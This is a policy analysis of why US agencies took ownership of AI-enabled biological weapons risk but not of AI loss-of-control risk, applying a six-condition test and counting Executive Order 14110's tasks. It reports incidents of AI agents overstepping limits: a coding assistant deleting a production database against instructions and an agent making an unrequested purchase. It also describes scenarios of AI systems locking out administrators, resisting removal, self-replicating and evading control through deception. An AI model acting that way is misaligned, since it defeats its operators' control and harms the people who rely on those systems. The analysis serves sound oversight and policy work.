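# AI loss-of-control risk and the lack of a US agency responsible for it

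## Loss of control, biological misuse and what it means for an agency to own a risk

Loss of control and biological misuse are two of the dangers that governments associate with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Biological misuse means people using AI to help make, obtain or use a biological weapon. Loss of control means one or more AI systems acting outside anyone's effective control, when people cannot readily regain it. When US officials began to worry about both in 2023, several federal departments already had laws, laboratories, budgets and response plans for biological threats, but no department had anything comparable for an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes. That gap is one possible reason federal work on AI risk came to lean toward biology, though there are rival explanations.

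### Two risks with different shapes

A small group with some laboratory training, but without the experience of a state weapons program, might want to release a pathogen in a crowded train station. Its members could ask an AI model which agent to choose, how to get it, and why last week's attempt failed. Apart from the use of AI, the US government has recognized this threat since at least 2011, when the Department of Homeland Security's *Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* listed 23 "national-level events" that could test the country's preparedness. One is a hostile non-state actor acquiring, weaponizing and releasing a biological agent against a concentration of people in the United States. Four others also involve disease or biological contamination, from pandemic influenza to foot-and-mouth disease in livestock. The list does not include AI.

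In one loss-of-control scenario from a 2025 collection by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks human administrators out of the infrastructure behind critical systems. Operations at hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI system blocks attempts to remove it, and recovery is slow. This account comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

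The train station plot has a culprit, whom police can look for and the threat of prison might deter. It also involves a known kind of weapon, which laboratories can detect and against which doctors may have a vaccine or a drug. In the lockout, there may be nobody to arrest, and the source of the harm may be a commercial product that worked properly the week before. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) judge that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices.

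Loss of control does not fit neatly into the 2011 list, which is divided into natural hazards, accidents, and "adversarial/human-caused" threats. A runaway AI system could count as an accident, but it might also behave like an adversary. The closest match is probably the pair of entries for cyber attacks, the only ones in the adversarial group whose descriptions mention no hostile actor. The list also includes only events with a distinct beginning and end, whereas Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as potentially a "creeping problem", with no identifiable day on which control was lost.

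The two risks can also overlap. Two of the scenarios that Stix and colleagues analyze end in an engineered pandemic. Doctors and public health officials would respond to a pandemic like this much as they would to any other, so part of the government's apparatus for biological threats would also help if an AI system caused the outbreak. That response would address the disease but would not stop the AI system.

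### How much control has to go

Definitions of loss of control vary widely. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts, uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An AI system that cheats on a test might meet the European wording, read literally, but could not meet the report's. The phrase already has established uses elsewhere in government. Aviation regulators can use it for an aircraft departing from its intended flight path, and nuclear regulators for a lost radioactive source.

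Stix and colleagues tried to get past this by asking what outcomes writers on the subject have in mind. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees:

- Deviation: the AI system causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
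- Bounded loss of control: the damage or suffering is great, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: the harm is maximal and permanent, as in human extinction.

Of the 12 concrete scenarios, eight are Bounded and four are Strict. None is a Deviation, but Stix and colleagues give that label to real incidents. In one, a coding assistant wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They use the term "loss of control" only for Bounded and Strict cases. The definition at the head of this section also excludes Deviations, since people regain control quickly in them.

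The line between Deviation and the rest comes from the 2011 Homeland Security assessment. For some events that assessment sets a minimum loss: $100 million for an earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire, and $1 billion for a cyber attack against data. Stix and colleagues took the highest of these figures, the $1 billion, and raised it to about $1.4 billion for inflation. They then placed every scenario on a scale from 0 to 100 by its estimated cost:

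score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The divisor represents $550 trillion, their figure for the loss of everything. On this scale the threshold is 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71. The exact threshold matters little for the scenarios, since all 12 would still be above it if it were $100 million.

The dollar scale that Stix and colleagues use follows the Homeland Security assessment less closely than it appears to, and the differences matter for real incidents. Homeland Security declined to put a dollar value on deaths and kept casualties and economic losses apart, while Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a proxy for all harm. Under the 2011 list, a cyber attack with physical effects became a national-level event if it killed one person. If an AI system caused such a death and $50 million of damage, the incident would count as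 a Deviation on the dollar scale, below the level of national concern. The list's bioterrorism entry has no minimum, so any release aimed at a crowd qualifies, even one that harms few people. The scale's two axes, severity and persistence, also measure the same thing, because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both. They acknowledge that money may be an imperfect measure and that none of their boundaries are exact.

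The middle degree, Bounded loss of control, is the useful one for a question about agencies. After a Strict loss of control there is no response to organize, so all the work has to be done beforehand. A Bounded one is a more familiar kind of emergency, in which somebody has to decide that it has begun, shut things down, keep hospitals working and pay for the response.

### A test of ownership

Saying that an agency "owns" a risk can mean anything from a paragraph on its website to a thousand employees. The comparison between biological misuse and loss of control needs something firmer, so it relies on six conditions:

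1. A legal duty. A law or a presidential order names the agency and tells it to deal with the risk. Without one, the work depends on the interest of whoever runs the office that year.
2. Appropriated money. Congress has voted funds for this purpose, and the work does not live off other programs.
3. Staff and facilities. The agency employs people who know the subject and has somewhere for them to work on it, such as a laboratory or a secure computing center.
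4. Accepted test methods. Specialists broadly agree on how to measure the danger and what counts as a bad result.
5. A response plan. Officials know what triggers an emergency, who takes charge and what each office does.
6. A congressional committee that asks questions. Its members hold hearings on the subject, and the agency's head has to explain any neglect in public.

This test is a working tool for the chapters that follow and does not come from a statute. An agency can pass it in part, for instance by having a clear duty but no money. The test favors old risks because committees, plans and laboratories accumulate over decades. Any new risk would fail most of the six conditions in its first year, whatever officials did. A poor result therefore means little at first, but more with each year that the conditions remain unmet.

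Two of the conditions are hard to meet for loss of control, for reasons unrelated to the US government. Somani and colleagues find no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to it or what the best warning signs are, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Even a well-funded agency would therefore have to develop its own tests.

The six conditions draw on an older literature about how government organizations behave. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) objected to explaining a government's acts as the choices of a single rational mind. One alternative he proposed treats them as the output of large organizations that follow routines. Government leaders divide problems into broad areas and hand each to an organization. Its staff develop standard procedures, prepare for a fixed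 set of "standard scenarios" and devise their own ways of scoring how well prepared they are. They judge the organization's health largely by "bodies assigned and dollars appropriated", and they find allies in congressional committees. Under this model, the best guide to what an organization will do tomorrow is what it does today. Allison's example is the Air Force's Tactical Air Command, which designed planes and trained pilots for combat with enemy aircraft. It hardly changed this scenario even though its more probable task in Vietnam was close support of troops on the ground.

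On this account, biodefense staff would quickly take up the case of a terrorist with a chatbot, because it requires only a small change to a scenario they already rehearse. An AI system that escapes its operators doesn't fit any agency's existing scenario. But Allison called the theory's propositions loosely formulated tendencies and allowed that dramatic change does happen in response to major crises. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the models' internal logic and concluded that they need substantial reformulation.

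Allison explains why officials overlook a new task, and James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) explains why they may refuse it. The book argues that each agency builds its own culture around its critical tasks. Wilson collected cases that contradict the popular view that bureaucrats grab whatever power and money they can, and the policy consultant davekasten recounts several of them in a review of the book. FBI leaders did not want money for narcotics investigations, because nobody can solve drug trafficking the way agents solve a kidnapping. Officials at the Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp program, which was two thirds of their budget. Staff at the Social Security Administration, who had taken pride in getting checks to the elderly on time, hated having to judge who was truly disabled; deadlines slipped and morale collapsed. Workplace safety inspectors wrote up minor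 violations that were easy to prove and neglected health hazards that were worse but hard to measure. The inspectors' case bears on the fourth condition, since it suggests that staff with no accepted way to measure a danger will work on one they can measure.

Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, finds this account incomplete. A "sense of mission" is hard to define in advance, so one can always decide afterwards that a task did not fit it. And if a new task costs money, Wilson has to explain why Congress would not simply provide the money. In Ting's mathematical model, legislators strategically choose whether to give two tasks to one agency or to separate agencies. When an agency's leaders want to do less on both tasks than the legislators want, one agency is often the better choice, because the legislators can reserve the largest reward for success on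 both. Otherwise they may do better to separate the tasks, so that effort meant for one can't go to the other. The model leaves out any natural kinship between tasks, which Ting points out is often unclear. In the 1930s, for example, policymakers could not easily tell whether food and drug advertising belonged with the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Trade Commission.

Wilson's cases suggest that an existing agency might formally accept responsibility for loss-of-control risk but give the work too few resources. Davekasten draws that conclusion, says that preparing for "superintelligent computer programs" may fit no existing agency, and leans toward new agencies whose staff want the work. Under Ting's approach, an investigator would first ask whether members of Congress wanted the work done at all.

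### How tasks and money arrive

Congress can assign an agency a task by statute, and the duty lasts until Congress changes the law. The president can also issue an executive order directing departments to do something within their existing powers, which a later president can revoke. A presidential memorandum works in much the same way but is less formal, often concerns national security and is sometimes secret. The 2011 risk assessment began with an instruction of this last kind, Presidential Policy Directive 8, the "PPD 8" in its title.

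The president proposes a budget, but only Congress can appropriate funds, which it usually does one year at a time. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would give the Department of Energy the task of evaluating how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. A president could order much of the same work without a new law, but the department would have to pay for it from funds Congress had already appropriated, within any limits Congress had set on their use.

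## Up to 2022: agencies for biological threats, none for autonomous AI

By the end of 2022, Congress had spent about thirty years giving federal agencies duties against biological weapons. The Departments of Homeland Security, Defense, Health and Human Services (HHS), and Energy did most of this work. Much of the system dates from the years after 2001, when anthrax letters killed five people in the weeks following the September 11 attacks. Congress had assigned no similar duties for an AI system that escapes its operators' control, although a few existing programs addressed parts of the problem.

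### Homeland Security

The department's coordinating body was the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. The department created it in late 2017 by combining an office for nuclear detection with the Office of Health Affairs, according to Defense Daily. Congress gave it a legal basis in the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2018. The office wrote the department's strategy for detecting and protecting against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, and coordinated with the rest of the government. Its head was the secretary's principal adviser on the subject but had no authority over other agencies' staff or money. Congress also set the office to expire after five years, so at the end of 2022 it had less than a year left.

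Homeland Security runs two warning systems for biological attacks. BioWatch, which dates from 2003, collects air samples and sends them to laboratories so that officials learn of an attack before patients fill the hospitals. The National Biosurveillance Integration Center combines other agencies' data on human, animal and plant disease and sends out alerts. Neither has a good record. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in *Biodefense* (2023) that the planned replacement for BioWatch might raise more false alarms. In 2015, GAO found that the center had limited access to the data it was supposed to combine.

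The department also has a laboratory, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick, an Army base in Maryland. The weapons office does not run it. The department's science directorate manages it under the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and a presidential directive on biodefense, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Fact Sheet* (2005). The center has more than 150 staff and about 52,000 square feet of laboratory space, some of it at biosafety level 4, the level for pathogens with no vaccine or treatment. Only seven facilities in the country had such space, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center*, a web page from the time of the COVID-19 pandemic. Half of the center studies how dangerous particular agents would be in an attack. The other half does forensic work, and the FBI would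 send it samples after an attack. It has tested envelopes of ricin mailed to public officials and has helped with more than 100 federal criminal cases.

### Defense

The Chemical and Biological Defense Program has the oldest founding law of the bodies that deal specifically with these weapons. In 1993 Congress told the secretary of defense to put a single office in charge of the program and made the Army responsible for coordinating the military services' research and purchasing. The U.S. Code also requires the program to have a separate account in the defense budget, which would make any attempt by a secretary to underfund it visible.

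The program's mission is to let American forces fight and win where an enemy uses chemical or biological weapons. It protects the public only indirectly, by supporting civilian authorities. *Partnering with the Department of Defense to Protect the Warfighter* (2022), a slide briefing published by the biotechnology trade association BIO, describes how three offices divide the work. One decides what the troops need, a science office develops the technology to meet those requirements, and an acquisition office turns it into equipment. The main laboratories and test sites are at Edgewood in Maryland, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and Fort Detrick, where the Army has an institute for infectious diseases. An interagency team agrees on standards for testing masks, detectors and other equipment.

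Congress also requires the department to report on the program each year, including the problems it ran into. The Department of Defense (2020) reported that all fourteen of the Army's deployable hospital systems with protection against chemical agents were unusable, because parts were obsolete and filters had expired. Some decontamination units were relying on 1940s technology. A department would be unlikely to volunteer such embarrassing details every year without a law requiring it.

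In the same report, the department warned that advances in biotechnology and manufacturing were bringing advanced capabilities within reach of small groups and individuals. GAO made a similar point about biotechnology that year. Biodefense officials were therefore already familiar with the idea that a new technology could give more people access to an old weapon.

### Health and Human Services

HHS is normally in charge when an outbreak threatens to overwhelm the states. The federal plan for such an event in this period was the Department of Homeland Security's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plans* (2017), which a newer edition has since replaced. The 2017 plan covered any infectious agent that affects people, whatever the cause. It came into use when HHS judged, in consultation with other agencies, that the response needed help from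 across the government, and it did not require a presidential disaster declaration. Officials were to treat the incident as possible terrorism until they established otherwise, and a separate branch of the plan covered intentional attacks and how doctors and emergency managers should work with the FBI.

Several parts of HHS have particular jobs in such a response:

- The Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response leads on emergency medicine. Congress created the position in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. Its office can send medical teams to help local hospitals and has a role in running the national stockpile of medicines.
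- The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of the same office, pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for CBRN weapons and pandemics. Few private customers would buy an anthrax drug, so without a public buyer many of these products would not exist.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) finds cases, identifies the pathogen and its source, and advises doctors on treatment.

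The CDC also helps control who may possess dangerous pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories must register before they handle certain agents and toxins, and the government can restrict or stop their work. The Agriculture Department runs the program with the CDC and mainly covers animal and plant diseases.

The Defense Department's 2020 report shows how strong this power is. The CDC, a civilian health agency, kept military laboratories idle because it doubted they were safe, even though this set back some military research. After equipment failures in 2018, it directed the Army's institute at Fort Detrick to shut down its high-containment work, and the suspension lasted from May 2018 to February 2019. In November 2019 the CDC was still allowing only limited work on six projects, under strict conditions and with an end date. The wait was longer at Dugway, where a laboratory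 was found in 2015 to have shipped anthrax spores that it had failed to kill completely. The CDC did not authorize the unit that took over the laboratory's work to handle such agents until January 2019, and in early 2020 the unit had still not resumed its high-containment work.

### Energy

The Energy Department's national laboratories have less of a claim to responsibility for biological risk, because they were founded for nuclear work. Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos design nuclear warheads, but they also employ microbiologists and have some of the world's fastest computers. They built an air-sampling system for the 2002 Winter Olympics that was the forerunner of BioWatch.

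The Department of Energy's strongest legal power is over nuclear secrets. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey of laws that might apply to AI, describes the Atomic Energy Act as prohibiting the disclosure of restricted data about nuclear weapons. The act has no equivalent provision for data about pathogens. In an emergency, Energy's role is to help. The 2017 plan does not list it among the most prominent agencies in a biological response, though the list is not exhaustive. Energy was not an original member of the government's biodefense committee and joined by invitation.

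The Department of Energy's biological work therefore depended heavily on other departments wanting its skills. An agency in that position can do a great deal about a risk without being responsible for it.

### The six conditions applied

The table applies the six conditions to the four departments as they stood in 2022. "Partly" is a matter of judgment in several cells.

| Condition | Homeland Security | Defense | HHS | Energy's laboratories |
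|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Yes, but the weapons office's mandate was due to expire in December 2023 | Yes, since 1993, mainly for the armed forces | Yes, as the lead for public health emergencies | Partly: a nuclear duty, with biology as a supporting task |
| Appropriated money | Yes | Yes, in a separate account | Yes | Partly: other departments paid for some of the work |
| Staff and facilities | Yes, including level-4 laboratories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
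| Accepted test methods | Partly: strong in forensics, weak in detecting attacks | Yes, for equipment and samples | Yes, for identifying disease and approving drugs | Partly: strong in science and modeling, but for other agencies' purposes |
| Response plan | Yes, as coordinator | Yes, for its own forces and in support of civilians | Yes, normally as lead | Partly, in support |
| Congressional overseer | Yes | Yes, with an annual report | Yes | Yes, but mostly for nuclear and energy matters |

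The US government was less prepared for the narrower danger of a person using AI to make a biological weapon than for biological threats in general. In 2022, no department had an accepted way to measure whether a chatbot made such a person more capable. The Fort Detrick center could identify a pathogen and the Defense Department could test a mask, but neither task involves a language model. The biodefense agencies did have a head start because they employed people who knew which laboratory steps were hard, had places to do secret work, and knew whom to call if there was an attack.

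### The nearest candidates for loss of control

Of the agencies that might have taken on loss of control, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had the task that came closest to covering AI in general. In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress told it to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST circulated drafts during 2022 and published the first full version in January 2023. The framework is advice to organizations that build or use AI, including a recommendation that they be able to shut down a system that departs from its intended function.

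NIST had the scientists to study loss of control, but it lacked almost everything else an agency responsible for the risk would need. Congress required it only to write guidance. It isn't a regulator, so it could not make a company follow the framework or hand over a model for testing. There was no accepted test for whether an AI system might evade control, and NIST had no emergency role if one did. The committees that oversee NIST could have asked why the framework was late, but NIST had no duty to address loss of control.

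The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created within Homeland Security in 2018, looks like a stronger candidate. It had its own budget and staff, congressional overseers, and a national plan for cyber incidents. Under that plan, the FBI leads the investigation while Homeland Security helps the victim restore its systems. CISA would probably have been among the first agencies to respond to the lockout that Stix and colleagues describe, in which hospitals and ports cannot use their computers.

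CISA's work concerns the networks under attack, though, and its methods look for weaknesses in software and signs of intruders. It was not responsible for examining AI models before release and had no authority to make an AI company switch off a model that was causing the damage. Most of its help to private companies is voluntary. In March 2022 Congress passed a law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but CISA first had to write the rules. CISA therefore met conditions two, three, five and six for cyber attacks, and some of this could also be used for loss of control, but it lacked the specific duty and the tests.

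The closest policy in substance was the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version in force in 2022, which dated from 2012, aimed to reduce failures in which a weapon attacks something its operators did not intend, a case of a machine acting outside human control. It required weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department had to test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials had to review some kinds before development and again before use.

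The directive applied only to the Defense Department and to weapons, and it excluded unarmed drones and systems for cyberspace operations. It would not have covered a commercial AI agent that copied itself to other computers. It used the words "loss of control" to mean unauthorized people seizing a weapon. It was also an internal policy rather than a law, so a later secretary could rewrite it, and it included no plan for a civilian emergency.

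Other laws gave the government powers that could have helped. Bullock and colleagues reviewed a long list of these laws in July 2024, most of which were already in force in 2022. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from industry. A section of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president order the seizure or shutdown of electronic devices in a national emergency. That power might extend to servers, but they thought its use unlikely. They concluded that existing powers could not add up to a full system for tracking and licensing AI. An agency could take responsibility for loss-of-control risk without such a system, since it could prepare for an emergency without licensing anyone. The president could perhaps have shut down a data center in 2022, but no office was responsible for working out when to advise it. The Commerce Department, which surveys important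 industries, had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994.

### The catastrophic risk law of December 2022

On December 23, 2022, Congress enacted the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defense policy law. The act concerns events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", such as severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and intentional or "accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". The list doesn't name AI, but loss of control reasonably fits the description of an accidental threat from an emerging technology. The act was probably the closest federal law had come to covering that risk.

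The secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) received three tasks:

1. They had to coordinate an assessment of these risks, consulting a long list of officials that included the Commerce Department's head of standards. A report was due to four congressional committees within a year and then every ten years. It had to estimate the likelihood and consequences of the threats over the next 30 years, where experts could credibly do so, and recommend new laws if needed.
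2. They had to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to the federal emergency plans. Its planners had to assume that several kinds of infrastructure were down, that state and local governments were barely functioning, and that the military was too busy to help much.
3. FEMA had to lead an exercise to test that strategy and report the results to Congress.

The act partly met three of the six conditions. It required an assessment of the risk, a limited response plan, and a report to committees that could ask questions. According to the U.S. Code, the act gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. The provisions included no money, laboratory or team. The response plan deals with people's basic needs after a catastrophe, such as food, shelter and working communications, whatever the cause. It does not cover finding a runaway AI system or turning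 it off. A report every ten years is also too infrequent for AI, whose capabilities can change a great deal in one year.

The original bill would have required the president to establish a standing interagency committee on global catastrophic risk, according to the summary in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The Senate committee had struck out the original language by the time it reported the bill in December, and the enacted provisions instead leave the coordination to Homeland Security and FEMA. RAND (2024) produced the assessment.

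Few people in government in 2022 thought that an AI system might escape its operators, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of the year, so it would be unfair to call the lack of an AI agency neglect by officials. The comparison still matters because it shows what the government had in place for each risk when AI began to draw attention a few months later.

### Many owners and no leader

People who studied the biodefense agencies closely did not consider them well organized. GAO has argued since March 2011 that biodefense needs permanent leadership with enough authority, time and money to coordinate the agencies. In 2015 the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former officials and experts, reached much the same view and called for a leader above the agencies. GAO told Congress that the panel had found White House offices usually became involved only when a biological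 issue affected one of their prominent existing responsibilities. Chris Currie, a GAO director, told ASIS International that officials set up temporary groups in each crisis and disbanded them once the panic had passed. He asked who was in charge: "Is it CDC? DHS? The White House?"

The Trump administration tried to fix this in September 2018 with a national biodefense strategy and a steering committee of eight agency heads under the secretary of HHS. Staff from three of the eight agencies welcomed it, telling GAO that the government had never before listed its biodefense activities in one place. But GAO's audit, *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020), found no clear process for joint decisions. It was unclear who would make or enforce a decision to move money from one department to another to fill a gap. GAO published the audit on February 19, 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading. Later that year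 Bartels and Brookes, in *Clear Lines of Responsibility Would Facilitate Implementation of the National Biodefense Strategy*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the system "extremely fragmented".

Joint exercises did not solve the problem either. The agencies ran 74 of them between 2009 and 2019, according to HSToday's report on a later GAO review. The exercises covered events such as anthrax attacks and influenza pandemics, which are good examples of the standard scenarios in Allison's theory. But the agencies did not routinely compare the results to see whether the same things kept going wrong. GAO made four recommendations to each of the four departments it thought most responsible.

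In *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021), the panel, by then called the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, reviewed how officials had carried out its 2015 proposals and how those proposals might have affected the early response to COVID-19. In October 2022 the Biden administration issued a new biodefense strategy and changed the governance structure again. As of March 2023, agencies had not implemented 21 of the 29 biodefense recommendations that GAO was tracking.

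This history makes it harder to claim that the government had biological threats under control. An agency can meet all six conditions and still do badly, and several agencies that meet them can interfere with each other. HHS, Defense and Homeland Security disputed or left unclear who should lead, though all three already accepted that biological attacks were part of their job.

The fragmentation of biodefense had an advantage for someone with a new concern about AI and biology. If one office was uninterested, another might take up the idea, and each had a budget it could argue to expand. Fragmentation could even make duplication more likely than neglect. In 2022, no agency was responsible for loss of control, so there was nothing yet to coordinate. GAO could address its biodefense recommendations to specific secretaries who already had relevant duties. An auditor concerned about AI escaping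 its operators would first have had to recommend that the government make someone responsible.

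## October 2023: what Executive Order 14110 asked of each department

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. The order could have made someone responsible for loss of control. It covered immigration, patents, competition and civil rights, and its fourth section, on safety and security, gave departments specific jobs, most with deadlines. The order's definitions listed evasion of human control as one of three dangers of powerful models, alongside weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The fourth section assigned tasks on each of the other two dangers but none specifically on evasion of human control.

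### The definition

The order created the legal category of the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model learns from broad data, mostly without human labeling, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety. The White House gave three examples of how a model could do this:

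- It could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons.
- It could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many targets.
- It could do so by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The order's phrase "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" is narrower than loss of control. An AI system that spread faster than its operators could shut it down would not need to deceive anybody. "Permitting" could also describe either a model that hides its own conduct or a model that helps a criminal hide from the authorities, which would be misuse.

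A definition determines which models the rest of an order covers but does not assign work to any official, so the three examples mattered in practice only if the order's tasks addressed them.

### From definition to tasks

The Energy Department had 270 days to develop a plan for tools that evaluate AI models, and had to carry it out as far as the law and its budget allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. Energy also had to build guardrails against those threats and use existing solutions where possible. The list did not include AI systems that evade their operators, though Energy could have added them.

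NIST had the same 270 days to write guidelines for AI developers. As part of this work, it had to start creating benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity", wording that let NIST add other areas. It also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers act like adversaries to find a system's flaws.

The order directed the secretary of commerce to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to do so. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST's red-teaming guidance was ready, the reports had to include any tests a company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, or "the possibility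 for self-replication or propagation".

Self-replication is the only recognizable form of loss of control in the section's tasks. If a model can copy itself to other computers, shutting down one copy may not stop it. But companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to disclose. The list also applied only until NIST wrote its own guidance, which could keep or drop it. It did not include deception, which the definition singled out as a means of evading human control.

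Until Commerce set its own conditions, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in a post that biological models would therefore get more oversight than general-purpose ones. That probably overstates the effect, since specialized models tend to need much less computing power. Still, the drafters had considered which models might fall below the general threshold for biological reasons, but they made no similar adjustment for models built to act by themselves.

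The order gave departments many tasks related to cyberattacks. Commerce had to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. Agencies had to assess how AI might make critical infrastructure more vulnerable, and the Treasury had to advise banks on AI-related cybersecurity risks. Defense and Homeland Security each had to try using AI to find and fix weaknesses in government software.

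One subsection covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make such weapons and to send the president a report, with recommendations for regulating or overseeing the AI models involved. Defense had 120 days to hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, to study AI and biological risk. The subsection's other tasks concerned companies that make DNA to order.

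### Counting the tasks

Counting tasks gives a rough measure of the difference. Here, an instruction with its own lead and deadline counts as one task. A list of products under a single deadline counts once, as does a joint instruction to two departments. An instruction without a deadline counts if it orders separate work, but a grant of legal powers does not count. Each task goes under the main risk named in its text, or under "several risks" if it is general.

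By this rule the fourth section contains 28 tasks. The table lists CBRN and general tasks one by one and groups the rest.

| Risk | Lead | Deadline | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Energy | 270 days | Tools and test sites for evaluating dangerous model outputs |
| CBRN | Homeland Security | 180 days | Report to the president on AI and CBRN threats |
| CBRN (biology) | Defense | 120 days | Contract for the National Academies study |
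| CBRN (biology) | White House science office | 180 days | Framework for screening DNA orders |
| CBRN (biology) | Commerce (NIST) | 180 days | Start of work with industry on screening standards |
| CBRN (biology) | Agencies funding life sciences | 180 days after the framework | Screening as a condition of grants |
| CBRN (biology) | Homeland Security | 180 days after the framework | Method for stress-testing the screening |
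| CBRN (biology) | Homeland Security | Yearly after that | Report on the stress tests |
| CBRN | Council of agency data officers | 270 days | Guidelines for security reviews of federal data |
| CBRN | All agencies | 180 days after the guidelines | Reviews of their own data |
| Cyberattack and infrastructure (9 tasks) | Commerce, Homeland Security, Defense, Treasury and others | 90 days or more, where set | Cloud rules, risk assessments, guidelines, advisory board, pilot projects |
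| AI-generated content (4 tasks) | Commerce, White House budget office, procurement council | 240 days or more, where set | Report and guidance on labeling and detection |
| Several risks | Commerce (NIST) | 270 days | Guidelines for safe development and red-teaming |
| Several risks | Commerce | 90 days | Required reports from companies |
| Several risks | Commerce | None | Technical thresholds for those reports |
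| Several risks | Commerce | 270 days | Report on models with publicly available weights |
| Several risks | White House national security and policy staff | 270 days | Draft memorandum on AI and national security |
| Loss of control | None | None | None |

CBRN has ten tasks, cyberattack and infrastructure nine, AI-generated content four, several risks five, and loss of control zero.

A different counting rule would change some of these numbers. Half of the ten CBRN tasks concern DNA screening, and counting those as one would leave six. Energy's tools also had to cover critical infrastructure, and the data guidelines had to cover "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities", so both could arguably go in other categories. Splitting the company reports by subject would give loss of control its first task, for self-replication, and CBRN an eleventh, for biology. No reasonable rule would give loss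 of control more than one or two. The count doesn't measure effort, since an advisory board and a set of testing tools each count as one task.

### The Homeland Security report

Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which was still operating after its original expiry date, wrote the CBRN report. The office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024, and the department published it on June 21, according to MeriTalk, a news site for government technology.

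The office judged that wider access to AI could help attackers plan and carry out CBRN attacks. It also found that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates and produced false information, as Axios (2024) reported. Laboratory access remained an obstacle for attackers, but the office warned that they might get around it, perhaps anonymously, through "cloud labs", where customers run experiments remotely.

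In *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, the office's head, Mary Ellen Callahan, told Nover why it had concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. Biden had asked about all four kinds of weapon, but AI-assisted work was further along in chemistry and biology, and some models already contained relevant formulas. The Department of Energy was writing a separate classified report on nuclear and radiological threats. Callahan had become "more sanguine" after studying the problem, partly because physically making a weapon was still hard.

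The recommendations included:

- criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to how dangerous a pathogen is, out of public databases that AI models could learn from;
- standard questions for testing language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses";
- training in CBRN threats for model testers who pass background checks or hold security clearances;
- checks on the customers of high-risk tools and services;
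- a standard framework for outside experts to test models before release.

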